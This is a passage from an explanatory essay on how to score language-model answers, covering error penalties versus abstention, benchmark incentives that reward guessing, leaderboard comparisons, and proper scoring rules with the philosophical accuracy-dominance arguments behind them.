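A threshold of 0.75 needs a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 0.9 needs a penalty of 9. One can instead score wrong answers 0 and give t points for abstaining, where t is the threshold. Subtracting t from all three scores and dividing by 1 − t turns 1, t and 0 into 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t), so the best decisions are the same under both schemes. Kalai and colleagues find the credit for abstaining easier to explain because it equals the threshold. If "I don't know" earns 0.75, a model should answer when it is more than 75% sure.

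The penalty is also the largest number of correct answers the scorer is willing to give up to avoid one error. A penalty of 3 corresponds to a threshold of 0.75, where a borderline answer is three times as likely to be right as wrong.

### Penalties of 0, 1 and 3

In the running example, the model's best answers are right 90% of the time on easy questions, 60% on medium ones and 20% on hard ones. The table gives the expected score for answering one question of each kind, then the total over all 300 questions for three policies.

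| | Penalty 0 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Answering an easy question | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Answering a medium question | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Answering a hard question | 0.2 | −0.6 | −2.2 |
| Total: answer everything | **170** | 40 | −220 |
| Total: abstain on hard questions | 150 | **100** | 0 |
| Total: answer only easy questions | 90 | 80 | **60** |

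The best policy depends on the penalty, but the designer doesn't need to set the penalty very precisely here. Any value between 0.25 and 1.5 leads to the same best policy as 1, and any value between 1.5 and 9 leads to the same best policy as 3. Above 9, the best policy is to abstain on every question.

A well-chosen penalty still gives poor results if the model is overconfident. Suppose the model's confidence is 95% on easy questions, 75% on medium ones and 50% on hard ones, as in the earlier calibration example, and the penalty is 2, which puts the threshold at about 67%. The model will answer the easy and medium questions and score 150 − 2 × 50 = 50 points. If it had answered only the easy questions, it would have scored 70. A higher penalty would stop it from answering the medium questions, but it would also stop some good answers on any topic where the model's confidence is accurate.

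### Why accuracy grading rewards guessing

Accuracy is the special case in which the penalty is 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is then never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the answers. Their proof covers any grader that gives each response 1 or 0, gives every abstention 0, and accepts at least one of the possible answers. The model's probabilities that each answer will be accepted therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one answer has a probability above 0. Giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining, which always scores 0.

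The proof doesn't apply to questions where "I don't know" is the correct answer, which some tests include. One question in BBQ, a test of social bias, describes a Christian and a Muslim running from an explosion and asks who planted the bomb, and the correct option is that nobody can tell.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten evaluations from four well-known leaderboards, mostly as they stood in mid-2025. They included MMLU-Pro and GPQA (multiple-choice exams), SWE-bench (repairs to real software) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions). Only WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even there, an "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 points for being unhelpful, while a fair reply with factual errors could get 5 or 6.

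Ten evaluations is a small sample. HELM, the collection behind one of the leaderboards, contains hundreds of others, including BBQ. To show that these ten get attention, Kalai and colleagues cite results on several of them published by Google, OpenAI and Stanford's AI Index Report. They argue that developers select data, architectures and algorithms partly by such scores, which builds a preference for guessing into the models. The survey is evidence that the incentive exists, but it doesn't measure how many false statements the incentive causes. Nobody has tested this by developing one large model under each kind of leaderboard.

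### Stating the penalty in the question

Exam candidates usually know whether wrong answers lose marks, and they guess accordingly. Kalai and colleagues propose giving models the same information through "open rubrics", which state the scoring in the prompt. For a penalty of 1, the prompt would say that a correct answer earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. For a penalty of 0, the prompt would tell the model to make its best guess. With a "closed rubric", the prompt contains only the question.

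Kalai and colleagues tested the idea on SimpleQA, using four models and a simple method of reducing errors. Each model answers twice, then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The researchers wanted to know which scoring systems would encourage a developer to adopt this check. The table gives average scores per question without and with the check.

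| Model | Closed rubric, penalty 0 | Closed rubric, penalty 1 | Open rubric, penalty 0 | Open rubric, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

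The check lowers every model's score under ordinary accuracy, which uses a closed rubric and no penalty, but raises every score in the other three columns.

Both closed-rubric columns score the same responses, so the difference between them is the share of wrong answers. For GPT-5, the check cut wrong answers from 44% to 14% of questions and correct ones from 49% to 42%. That is 30 fewer errors and 7 fewer correct answers per 100 questions, which is a net gain if the penalty for an error is more than about a quarter of the credit for a correct answer. Gemini 3 Pro had the least favourable trade-off, breaking even at a penalty of about half that credit. Adding a modest penalty to the closed rubric would therefore have been enough to favour the check.

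Abstaining is pointless under an open rubric with no penalty, so Kalai and colleagues changed the method there and had the model choose the better of its two answers. The gains of 0.01 or 0.02 in that column come from the second attempt, and they do not show that abstaining more often can raise accuracy. The open rubric does separate what a model knows from how willing it is to guess. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy without the check rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when the prompt invited it to guess, so ordinary accuracy had understated its knowledge considerably.

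The same thing happened with the two smaller OpenAI models compared at the start. With a closed rubric, o4-mini answered 20.6% of questions correctly and GPT-5-mini 16.0%, but GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2%. When the prompt said that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini abstained on only 1.5% and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%.

Kalai and colleagues also tried stated penalties of 3 and 9. Without the check, all four models had negative average scores at both, so always abstaining would have scored higher. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were right at a penalty of 3, or fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence. But a model with reasonable credences could also get a negative score if it failed to act on them, as GPT-5-nano seemed to do when Wang and colleagues raised the stakes. Asking the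 models for their confidence as well would help separate the two explanations.

### Who should set the penalty

A benchmark can apply the same penalty to every wrong answer. The usual penalty is 1, which Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses under the name "net score". A single penalty makes models easy to compare, and Kalai and colleagues consider this approach arguably better than plain accuracy. But they object that the 50% confidence threshold implied by a penalty of 1 doesn't suit every question. Inventing the meaning of an acronym does much less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift, and overestimating that limit is worse than underestimating it.

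OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the three outcomes without giving them numbers, so any penalty greater than zero fits its ranking. In the running example, a penalty of 0.1 favours answering everything, a penalty of 1 favours skipping the hard questions, and a penalty of 3 favours answering only the easy ones. A designer who follows the Model Spec to the letter could train a model that behaves in any of these three ways. The ranking is a reasonable statement of principle, but to turn it into a training reward, whoever writes the reward function has to choose a specific penalty, knowingly or not.

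The remaining option is for the user to state the penalty. This is closest to James's view that the balance between seeking truth and avoiding error depends on a person's own hopes and fears. It also allows one model to serve both a quiz player and a structural engineer. The main objection, which Kalai and colleagues raise themselves, is that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model could do well under open rubrics and still guess freely in ordinary use, when the user states no penalty. They suggest that closed rubrics with penalties suited to each context could test whether a model accounts for the seriousness of an error without being told the penalty, though they think such harms would be hard to assess.

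It seems best for whoever deploys the model to set a default for the intended use, and for users to be able to override it. To choose the default, the deployer has to put all three outcomes on one scale, including abstention, which is rarely free. James insisted that leaving a question open carries its own risk of losing the truth, and Chow's rule allows for this by giving rejection a cost. In general,

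penalty = (value of abstaining − value of a wrong answer) ÷ (value of a correct answer − value of abstaining)

Suppose a correct answer saves a support agent 10 minutes, a wrong one wastes 30, and an "I don't know" wastes 2. The penalty is (−2 + 30) ÷ (10 + 2), or about 2.3, and the threshold is 70%. Ignoring the 2 minutes lost to abstaining would give a penalty of 3 and a threshold of 75%, so the model would withhold some answers worth giving.

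*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) evaluates retrieval-augmented systems, which look up documents before answering, with a penalty of 4 for wrong answers because, it argues, a company's knowledge-base assistant should answer only when it is at least 80% confident. The evaluation applied the penalty afterwards, without telling the systems about it, to measure how readily the products abstain as sold. An open rubric, which tells the model the penalty, instead measures whether the model can change its confidence threshold on request. A designer who wants both a sensible default and user control needs to run both kinds of test.

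### How current benchmarks score abstention

The most prominent test with an error penalty is AA-Omniscience, run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software, science and the humanities, which models answer without tools or documents. The main score is

100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

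This is a penalty of 1, multiplied by 100. A partly correct answer, such as "25" when the answer is 24.8, scores 0, the same as an abstention. The prompt doesn't state the penalty. According to *Beyond Confidence* (2026), the prompt tells models that if they do not know, it is better to make that clear than to get the answer wrong. Like the Model Spec, this ranks the outcomes without giving numbers. A model that interprets it cautiously and answers only when 75% sure will score lower than one that happens to use a 50% threshold. In the running example, the cautious model would get 80 points instead of 100.

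When the test appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that abstained on everything would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues list this as a limitation of the score. It follows from the penalty of 1, because nearly all the models gave more wrong answers than right ones. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with a score of 4.8, although it was less accurate (36%) than GPT-5 and Grok 4 (both 39%).

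Scores have risen a great deal since. Artificial Analysis introduced a harder version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, in October 2026. Gemini 4 Carbon leads its leaderboard with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of the three, at 68%.

The ranking of these models depends heavily on the penalty. Fable 5.1's accuracy and score imply that it answers about 22% of questions incorrectly. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply that it answers about 59% correctly and 5% incorrectly. Fable 5.1 would lead if the penalty were below about 0.5. At a penalty of 3, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 close to zero if neither model changed its answers. However, a prompt that stated the higher penalty could make Fable 5.1 abstain more often.

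A penalty of 1 can also hide a change in behaviour. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis compared Fable 5.1 with its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, on the older version of the test. Accuracy had risen from 65.4% to 67.2%, and wrong answers by almost exactly the same amount, from about 22.0% to 23.8% of questions, so the two models had the same score. The older model would have been better for a user for whom a wrong answer does more harm than a correct answer does good.

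Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both released in November 2026, at the highest effort setting. Astra has the second-highest accuracy on the same test, after Claude Fable 5.2. With a hallucination rate of 59%, Astra would need to answer about 71% of questions correctly to match Gemini 4 Carbon's score of 54.

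The hallucination rate is a poor target on its own. A model that always abstains has a rate of zero. On an earlier 2026 leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters. A model that gets 95% of questions right but guesses wrongly on the rest has a rate of 100%.

Combining the hallucination rate with accuracy can lower a model's score when it answers more questions correctly. The Intelligence Index, a widely quoted overall ranking from Artificial Analysis (2026), now takes 10% of its score from accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% from "non-hallucination" on the same test. Suppose non-hallucination is one minus the hallucination rate, and a model resembling Fable 5.1 gets 680 of 1,000 questions right, gets 220 wrong and abstains on 100. It earns 6.8 points for accuracy and 1.56 for non-hallucination, or 8.36 in total.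 If it then answered ten of the abstained questions correctly and made no new errors, its hallucination rate would rise from 220/320 to 220/310, and its total would fall to 8.35. A fixed error penalty cannot have this effect, because each correct answer adds a point regardless of how the model did on other questions.

Still, the index now gives some weight to avoiding errors, which most of the leaderboards in Kalai and colleagues' survey did not. Developers can avoid the argument over weights by publishing the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) does this for SimpleQA, using figures from the GPT-5 system card. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%, while o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. Readers can apply their own penalty to these figures, and o4-mini scores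 higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 1/25 of the credit for a correct one.

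## Use a proper rule when the model states a probability

When a model answers under an error penalty of 3, a user can infer that its confidence was above 75%, but not whether it was 76% or 99%. If the model also states a probability, each user can apply their own penalty to the same answer. The designer then has to score that probability, and some natural scoring methods teach the model to state one that differs from its actual confidence.

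### What makes a rule proper

A scoring rule for a stated probability has two parts. Write s(1, x) for the loss when the model states the probability x and its answer is right, and s(0, x) for the loss when the answer is wrong. If the probability of being right is p, the expected loss is

p × s(1, x) + (1 − p) × s(0, x)

The rule is proper if, for every p, reporting x = p minimises the expected loss. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected loss. A training algorithm that maximises reward can use 1 minus the loss as its reward, which leaves the best report unchanged. Some papers, including *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007), use "proper" to mean "strictly proper".

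Suppose a system shows the model's answer whenever the stated probability is above 75%, and applies a penalty of 3 if the shown answer is wrong. This rule is proper because an honest report always leads to the better decision. But it is not strictly proper, because a model that is 80% confident gets the same score whether it states 80% or 99%.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the report and the outcome, so the loss is (1 − x)² for a right answer and x² for a wrong one. Two lines of algebra prove that it is strictly proper:

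expected loss = p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = x² − 2px + p

= (x − p)² + p(1 − p)

The stated probability x affects only the term (x − p)², which is zero when x = p and positive otherwise. Being off by d therefore adds d² to the expected loss. In an example from Predd and colleagues, a forecaster whose probability for an event is 0.6 expects a loss of 0.24 from stating 0.6 and 0.2425 from stating 0.65, so the incentive to correct a small error is weak. A model that writes 95% where 60% would be right adds about 0.12 to its expected loss.

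The log score, used as a loss, is −ln x for a right answer and −ln(1 − x) for a wrong one. The proof is just as short:

expected loss = −p ln x − (1 − p) ln(1 − x)

slope of the expected loss = (x − p) ÷ [x(1 − x)]

The slope is negative when x is below p and positive when x is above it, so the expected loss has its only minimum at x = p. The log loss is the cross-entropy loss used in pretraining, applied to two outcomes instead of a whole vocabulary. The Brier loss on one answer never exceeds 1, but the log loss has no upper limit. A model that writes 99% beside a wrong answer gets a loss of 4.6, and one that writes 100% gets an infinite loss. Predd and colleagues point out that a strictly proper rule can give an infinite loss only when a forecaster is completely certain and wrong. If a wrong answer at 90% gave an infinite loss, a forecaster who believed the probability was 90% would expect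 an infinite loss from saying so, and honesty could not be the single best policy.

### Why absolute error fails

Absolute error looks at least as natural as either of these. The loss is the plain distance between the report and the outcome, 1 − x for a right answer and x for a wrong one. For a model with a credence of 0.7, the expected loss is

0.7(1 − x) + 0.3x = 0.7 − 0.4x

This expected loss keeps falling as x rises to 1. It is 0.42 if the model writes 70% and 0.30 if it writes 100%. Under this rule, a model does best by writing 100% whenever its credence is above 0.5 and 0% whenever it is below.

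In *Accuracy and Coherence* (2009), the philosopher James Joyce derives a formula for the case where the loss is some other power of the distance. The table applies it to a credence of 0.7.

| Power of the distance | Best report at a credence of 0.7 |
|---|---|
| 1 (absolute error) | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.84 |
| 2 (Brier score) | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.60 |

Powers below 2 push reports towards the extremes, and powers above 2 push them towards 0.5. The square is the only power that gives an honest report the best expected score at every credence.

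The same rules can score the whole running example of easy, medium and hard questions. The table shows the average loss per question under each rule for four ways the model might state its confidence. The percentages in the first row match the model's accuracy.

| Stated on easy, medium and hard questions | ECE | Brier | Log | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 60%, 20% | 0 | **0.163** | **0.50** | 0.327 |
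| 95%, 75%, 50% | 0.167 | 0.202 | 0.59 | 0.363 |
| 57% on everything | 0.003 | 0.246 | 0.68 | 0.491 |
| 100%, 100%, 0% | 0.233 | 0.233 | infinite | **0.233** |

As before, ECE is nearly the same for the first and third rows. Absolute error ranks the last row best, where the model never expresses uncertainty. The Brier and log scores both rank the first row best, but they order the last two rows differently. Two strictly proper rules can therefore rank the same report best and still order the worse ones differently.

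Joyce describes a result by the meteorologist Allan Murphy that explains the Brier column. If answers are grouped by stated confidence, the Brier score is the sum of two averages: the squared gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and the variance of the outcomes within each group, which is accuracy × (1 − accuracy). These are 0.038 and 0.163 for the overconfident model in the second row, and almost zero and 0.246 for the constant 57%. The score therefore penalizes both poor calibration and poor sorting of right answers from wrong ones. Joyce warns against pursuing good calibration or good sorting alone. For example, a model that gave 0% to every right answer and 100% to every wrong one would sort them perfectly but be as badly calibrated as possible.

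In training, the answer key decides which answers are right, so p is the frequency of right answers among questions the model cannot tell apart, not the model's own credence. Reporting that frequency gives the lowest average loss. On the earlier hard question where half of the samples agreed, writing 50% gives an average loss of 0.25, while writing the true frequency, 20%, gives 0.16. If we treat the share of samples that agreed as the model's credence, the Brier score rewards the calibrated report of 20% over the honest report of 50%. The two reports are the same only if the model's credence already matched the frequency or training also changes the credence to match it.

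A proper rule stays proper if some questions count more than others, but not if the weight depends on whether the answer is right. If wrong answers count double under the Brier score, a model with a 70% chance of being right does best by stating a probability of about 54%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) reports Ben Levinstein's general result that strict propriety fails once the importance of a claim varies with how the world turns out.

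### The convex curve behind every proper rule

The Brier and log scores belong to an infinite family, and one construction produces all of it. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the result from McCarthy, who in 1956 covered finite sets of outcomes, to the general version that Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery published in 2007. The statistician Leonard Savage worked out a form of it in 1971. For a single claim, and with rewards instead of losses, it is

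reward = G(x) + G′(x) × (outcome − x)

Here the outcome is 1 or 0, G is a strictly convex function (a curve that bends upwards everywhere), and G′ is its slope.

Such a rule is strictly proper because the curve is strictly convex on the interval from 0 to 1, so it lies above each of its tangent lines except at the point where they touch. If the model reports x, its reward is the height of the tangent at x, measured at 1 if the answer is right and at 0 if it is wrong. A model with probability p of being right averages these two heights with weights p and 1 − p, so its expected reward is the height of that tangent at p. Only the tangent that touches the curve at p is as high as the curve there, so the model maximizes its expected reward only by reporting p.

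For the Brier score, G(x) = −x(1 − x). A report of 0.7 corresponds to the tangent to G at 0.7, whose heights at 1 and 0 are −0.09 and −0.49, the negatives of the Brier losses for a right and a wrong answer. At 0.5 the tangent is at −0.29 and the curve is at −0.25. So if a model has an even chance of being right but states 70%, its expected score is 0.04 lower than if it had stated 50%, which is the square of its 0.2 error. For the log score, G(x) = x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x).

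The picture also shows why there are no other proper rules. Under any rule, the expected reward for a fixed report is a straight line in p. If the rule is proper, a model can do no better than report honestly, so the expected reward for honesty at each p is the height of the highest line there. These heights form the upper edge of the lines, which is always convex. Each report's line touches that edge where p equals the report. Where the edge is straight, several reports share a line and tie, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper.

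A designer can use this to build rules that treat right and wrong answers differently. Cubing the distance in both cases gives an improper rule, as the table of powers showed, but a designer can keep (1 − x)³ as the loss for a right answer and find a matching loss for a wrong one. When x moves slightly from the honest report, the two losses, weighted by p and 1 − p, must change by equal and opposite amounts. That condition fixes the loss for a wrong answer up to a constant, and Joyce, following Allan Gibbard, gives it as (3x² − 2x³) ÷ 2. Writing 0% beside a right answer now gives a loss of 1, while writing 100% beside a wrong answer gives a loss of only 0.5. The honest probability is still the unique best report. An equivalent construction by Mark Schervish builds each rule from weights on confidence thresholds, and *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) works through both.

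### Accuracy dominance

A proper rule gives people a reason to report the probability they actually hold. Philosophers use the same rules to judge the credences themselves. They count a credence as more accurate the closer it is to 1 when the claim is true, or to 0 when it is false. A poor score is a criticism of the belief, but Joyce stresses that it is not an incentive, since people do not choose their beliefs to earn a score.

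The main result concerns coherent credences, which are those that obey the laws of probability. For example, coherent credences in a claim and its negation sum to 1, and a person with coherent credences is never more confident that someone was born in Vienna than that they were born in Austria. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.7 in a claim A and 0.5 in not-A. The table compares the total Brier loss of these two credences with that of a coherent alternative.

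| Credence in A and in not-A | Loss if A is true | Loss if A is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

The second pair is more accurate whether A is true or false, so it dominates the first.

Each pair of credences is a point in a square, with the credence in A along one side and the credence in not-A along the other. The perfect credences are at the corner (1, 0) if A is true and at (0, 1) if A is false, and the coherent pairs lie on the straight line between these corners. The Brier loss is the squared distance from a point to the corner that matches the facts. The point (0.7, 0.5) lies off the line, and the nearest point on the line is (0.6, 0.4), at a squared distance of 0.02. The segment between these two points meets the line at a right angle, so by Pythagoras' theorem, moving to (0.6,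 0.4) reduces the squared distance to each corner by exactly 0.02. The points on the line that dominate (0.7, 0.5) are those with a credence in A between about 0.588 and 0.608.

Bruno de Finetti proved this kind of result for the Brier score, and Joyce built a philosophical argument on the idea in 1998. If incoherent credences are less accurate than some alternative no matter what, Joyce reasoned, they are defective by the standard of truth alone, without any appeal to bets or other practical consequences. Predd and colleagues then proved the result for a much wider class of measures. They assume that the credences cover a finite number of claims, that the loss for each claim follows a strictly proper and continuous rule, and that the total loss is the sum over claims. Continuity means that a tiny change in a credence never makes the loss jump, though the loss may grow without limit, as the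 log loss does. Under these conditions:

- for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set has a lower total loss however the world turns out;
- for a coherent set, no other set does at least as well in every case.

The proof generalises the picture of the square. Each consistent way the world could be gives a corner, with a 1 for every true claim and a 0 for every false one. The coherent credences are exactly the weighted averages of these corners, and together they form a solid shape with flat sides. Every strictly proper rule also supplies its own substitute for squared distance, the Bregman divergence. It is the gap between the convex function behind the rule and a tangent to it:

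d(y, x) = Φ(y) − Φ(x) − ∇Φ(x) · (y − x)

Here Φ adds up the convex functions for the individual claims and ∇Φ is its slope in each direction. The total loss of the credences x in a given world is d(corner, x), plus an amount that does not depend on x. Let f be an incoherent set of credences and g the nearest coherent set, measured by the smallest d(g, f). Predd and colleagues prove a counterpart of Pythagoras' theorem, which holds for every coherent y:

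d(y, g) ≤ d(y, f) − d(g, f)

The corners are coherent, so moving from f to g lowers the loss in every world by at least d(g, f), which is positive. When the rule can give an infinite loss, the proof needs extra steps near the edges, but the conclusion is the same.

The second half of the theorem, that coherent credences are not dominated, follows from strict propriety. A coherent set of credences assigns a probability to each way the world could be. Its average loss, weighted by those probabilities, is lower than any rival's. A rival that did at least as well in every world would have an average loss no higher than that, so no such rival exists. The argument would be much weaker without this half because, as Alan Hájek has urged, there is little point in showing that incoherent credences are dominated if coherent ones are too.

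### What dominance establishes

Dominance gives a reason to reject incoherent credences without any evidence about the claims in question, but it doesn't show that coherent credences are good. Suppose a model gives 0.99 to its answer on a hard question and 0.01 to the negation. These credences are coherent, so nothing dominates them. But if such answers are right 20% of the time, the expected Brier loss over the two claims is about 1.57. Credences of 0.2 and 0.8 would have an expected loss of 0.32, and even the incoherent pair 0.7 and 0.5 would do better than the model's credences, at 0.66.

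Coherence also does not imply that the model is well informed. A model that gives 0.5 to every claim and 0.5 to its negation is coherent and, over all of those claims together, perfectly calibrated, yet its probabilities do not distinguish true claims from false ones. The theorem applies to whatever numbers are scored, so it cannot show whether a model's stated probabilities match its credences. A model could have one coherent set of credences and state a different coherent set.

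If a model states only one probability per question, as in most of the experiments described so far, dominance doesn't constrain it, because any number from 0 to 1 is coherent for a claim that might be true or false. The theorem matters when a model rates several competing answers, or a claim and its negation. Predd and colleagues give an example in which one event includes another, as being born in Austria includes being born in Vienna. A forecast of 95% for Vienna and 55% for Austria does worse in all three possible cases than a forecast of 60% for Vienna and 90% for Austria.

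A tester can look for such violations without an answer key, so coherence is easy to check, but a model can pass and still be wrong about everything. *Probability Contracts* (2026) addresses this by comparing stated probabilities with exact known answers. It measures disagreement between a model's reports separately from the error they share, and it also measures the loss from acting on the reports.

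Whether the accuracy argument applies to a language model may depend on how the model was trained. According to *Are language models rational?* (2024), a purely pretrained model has internal states that count as correct only if they help it predict text, so there is no reason to hold its credences to the laws of probability. The paper argues that once developers fine-tune the model for truthfulness, the accuracy argument applies to it as it does to people. The argument also assumes that a credence does not affect whether the claim is true, and this assumption can fail when a model chooses the answer it then rates.

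### Objections and replies

The dominance argument works only with the right accuracy measure. When exactly one of three answers is correct, credences of 1/3 in each are coherent and credences of 0 in all three are not. Under absolute error, the coherent credences lose 4/3 whichever answer is correct and the incoherent ones lose only 1, so dominance favours the incoherent credences. The Brier score reverses the order, with losses of 2/3 for the coherent credences and 1 for the incoherent ones. A critic can therefore complain that requiring strict propriety assumes the conclusion, especially because its definition already favours coherent credences by requiring each coherent set to have the lowest expected loss when calculated from those same credences.

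Joyce's 1998 argument did not assume propriety. It relied on several other conditions. One was that if two different sets of credences are equally inaccurate, the set halfway between them must be less inaccurate than either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* recounts Patrick Maher's reply. Maher defended absolute error as a natural measure, pointed out that Joyce's reasons support only the weaker condition that the halfway set is no *more* inaccurate, and proved that the dominance argument can fail under that condition.

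By 2009 Joyce had a different defence. Someone who knows only that a die is fair should have a credence of 5/6 that it will not land on six. If absolute error measured accuracy, this person would expect certainty to be more accurate than 5/6. The same is true for the other five faces, so they would expect to do best by being certain that no face will come up. Joyce argues that a measure is faulty if it makes people regard the credences that fit their evidence as worse than some alternative. Any coherent credences could fit someone's evidence, for example if that person knew the objective chances. Under a good measure, then, anyone with coherent credences must expect them to be more accurate than any others. This requirement is called strict propriety.

 

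This reply avoids the circularity the critic alleges, at least in its main step. Its premise is only that coherent credences are sometimes the right ones to have, and the theorem is still needed to rule out incoherent ones. Hájek objects that not every coherent set of credences could match the objective chances. His objection matters for language models because they often rate their answers to mathematical questions, and it is unclear whether chances between 0 and 1 exist for such questions. Joyce also proved a dominance theorem that does not assume propriety. It requires that accuracy improve whenever credences move closer to the truth, that no coherent credences be dominated, and that the measure be continuous and finite. The last condition excludes the log score.

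Later work has reduced the assumptions the argument needs. Pruss (2022) notes that propriety is fairly plausible but that strict propriety is harder to defend, because it requires ruling out ties. *Strict Propriety is Weak* (Campbell-Moore and Levinstein, 2021) shows that ties need no separate argument, because a measure is strictly proper if it is proper, adds up over claims, and always improves when a credence moves closer to the truth. A tie between two reports requires a straight stretch of the convex curve between them, and all the reports within that stretch share one tangent line, so they earn the same reward. Moving towards the truth within the stretch would then improve nothing, which contradicts the third assumption. Absolute error meets that assumption but is not even weakly proper, so one still needs a reason to reject it.

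Other results relax the conditions on the total loss. *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination* (Pruss, 2021) extends the theorem to measures that are not sums of scores for individual claims. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (Pruss, 2021) replaces continuity with a weaker condition and proves that no weaker condition is enough.

The charge of circularity has less force against a designer than against a philosopher. A philosopher trying to persuade a sceptic that credences should be coherent cannot start from a measure that only a believer in coherence would accept. But a designer who wants the model to write numbers that users can treat as probabilities can choose a strictly proper rule simply because it rewards such numbers.

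Aaron Bronfman raised a different problem: the measures may disagree about how an incoherent person should change their credences. Pettigrew (2018), in *Replies to commentators on Accuracy and the Laws of Credence*, gives the example of Phil, who has a credence of 0.9 in a claim and 0.2 in its negation. Under the log score, the coherent credences that dominate Phil's put between 0.849 and 0.859 on the claim. The range is 0.839 to 0.848 under the spherical score, another strictly proper rule, with a loss of 1 − (probability given to what happened) ÷ √(x² + (1 − x)²). Pettigrew reports that no credences, coherent or not, dominate Phil's under both measures. If both measures are legitimate, any change that is safe under one risks a loss under the other, so Phil may have no clear reason to change his credences.

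Joyce replies that the objection no longer applies if only one measure is correct in any given context, even if nobody knows which. Pettigrew disagrees, because someone unsure which measure is correct has to consider four possibilities (the claim is true or false, and either measure may be the right one), and no alternative beats Phil's credences in all four. Pettigrew instead adds a symmetry condition that leaves the Brier score as the only legitimate measure. In training, the designer settles the question by writing a particular rule into the reward. The disagreement is also small in this example, where the two ranges together span only two percentage points.

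Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson object that the evidence may rule out every dominating alternative. Suppose someone knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and has a credence of 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. Under the Brier score, every pair of credences that dominates theirs has a credence in heads other than 0.7. To guarantee greater accuracy, the person would have to give up the one credence that the evidence clearly supports.

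One reply is to use the chances. Credences of 0.7 and 0.3 have an expected loss of 0.42 under the known chance, compared with 0.51 for the original pair, but they do not dominate that pair because they do worse if the coin lands tails. Pettigrew has proposed a principle that rules out credences when some particular alternative has lower expected inaccuracy under every possible chance function. It requires this person to keep 0.7 for heads and lower the credence in tails. Meacham doubts that accuracy alone can justify all such principles, or that they are compatible with one another. Even if the reply succeeds, it adds a premise about chance that the original argument did not need.

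A designer faces the same choice when a model assigns 70% to an answer and 60% to its negation. Moving the two figures to the nearest coherent pair, 55% and 45%, is certain to lower the Brier loss. But if the model's 70% answers are right 70% of the time on held-out questions, the expected loss after that change is 0.465. Keeping the 70% and changing the other figure to 30% lowers it to 0.42.

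## Decide whether error aversion should change the probability itself

Someone who fears error more than they value truth needs a higher credence before believing a claim outright. A stronger view is that their credence should also be closer to 0.5 than that of a bolder person with the same evidence. If this view is right, a designer who wants a cautious model should train it to write 60% where a bold model would write 70%. If it is wrong, both models should write the same number, and caution should affect only how that number is used.

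Sophie Horowitz, in *Epistemic Value and the "Jamesian Goals"* (2017), discusses an example adapted from Thomas Kelly. Two people have the same evidence about an election and agree that it favours the Democrat. The one who cares more about believing truths has a credence of 0.7 in a Democratic win, while the one who cares more about avoiding error has a credence of 0.6. Kelly finds it plausible that both are rational, much as two diners with different tastes can rationally order different food. Ben Levinstein similarly suggests that credences near 0.5 avoid great inaccuracy but give up the chance of great accuracy, and that rational people may differ over that trade-off.

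### Horowitz's argument

Horowitz first asks how a preference for truth or for avoiding error could enter a theory of credence. The natural place is the scoring rule a person uses to measure accuracy. A truth-seeker's rule might give a large bonus for raising credence in a true claim from 0.8 to 0.9, while an error-averse person's rule might give a small one.

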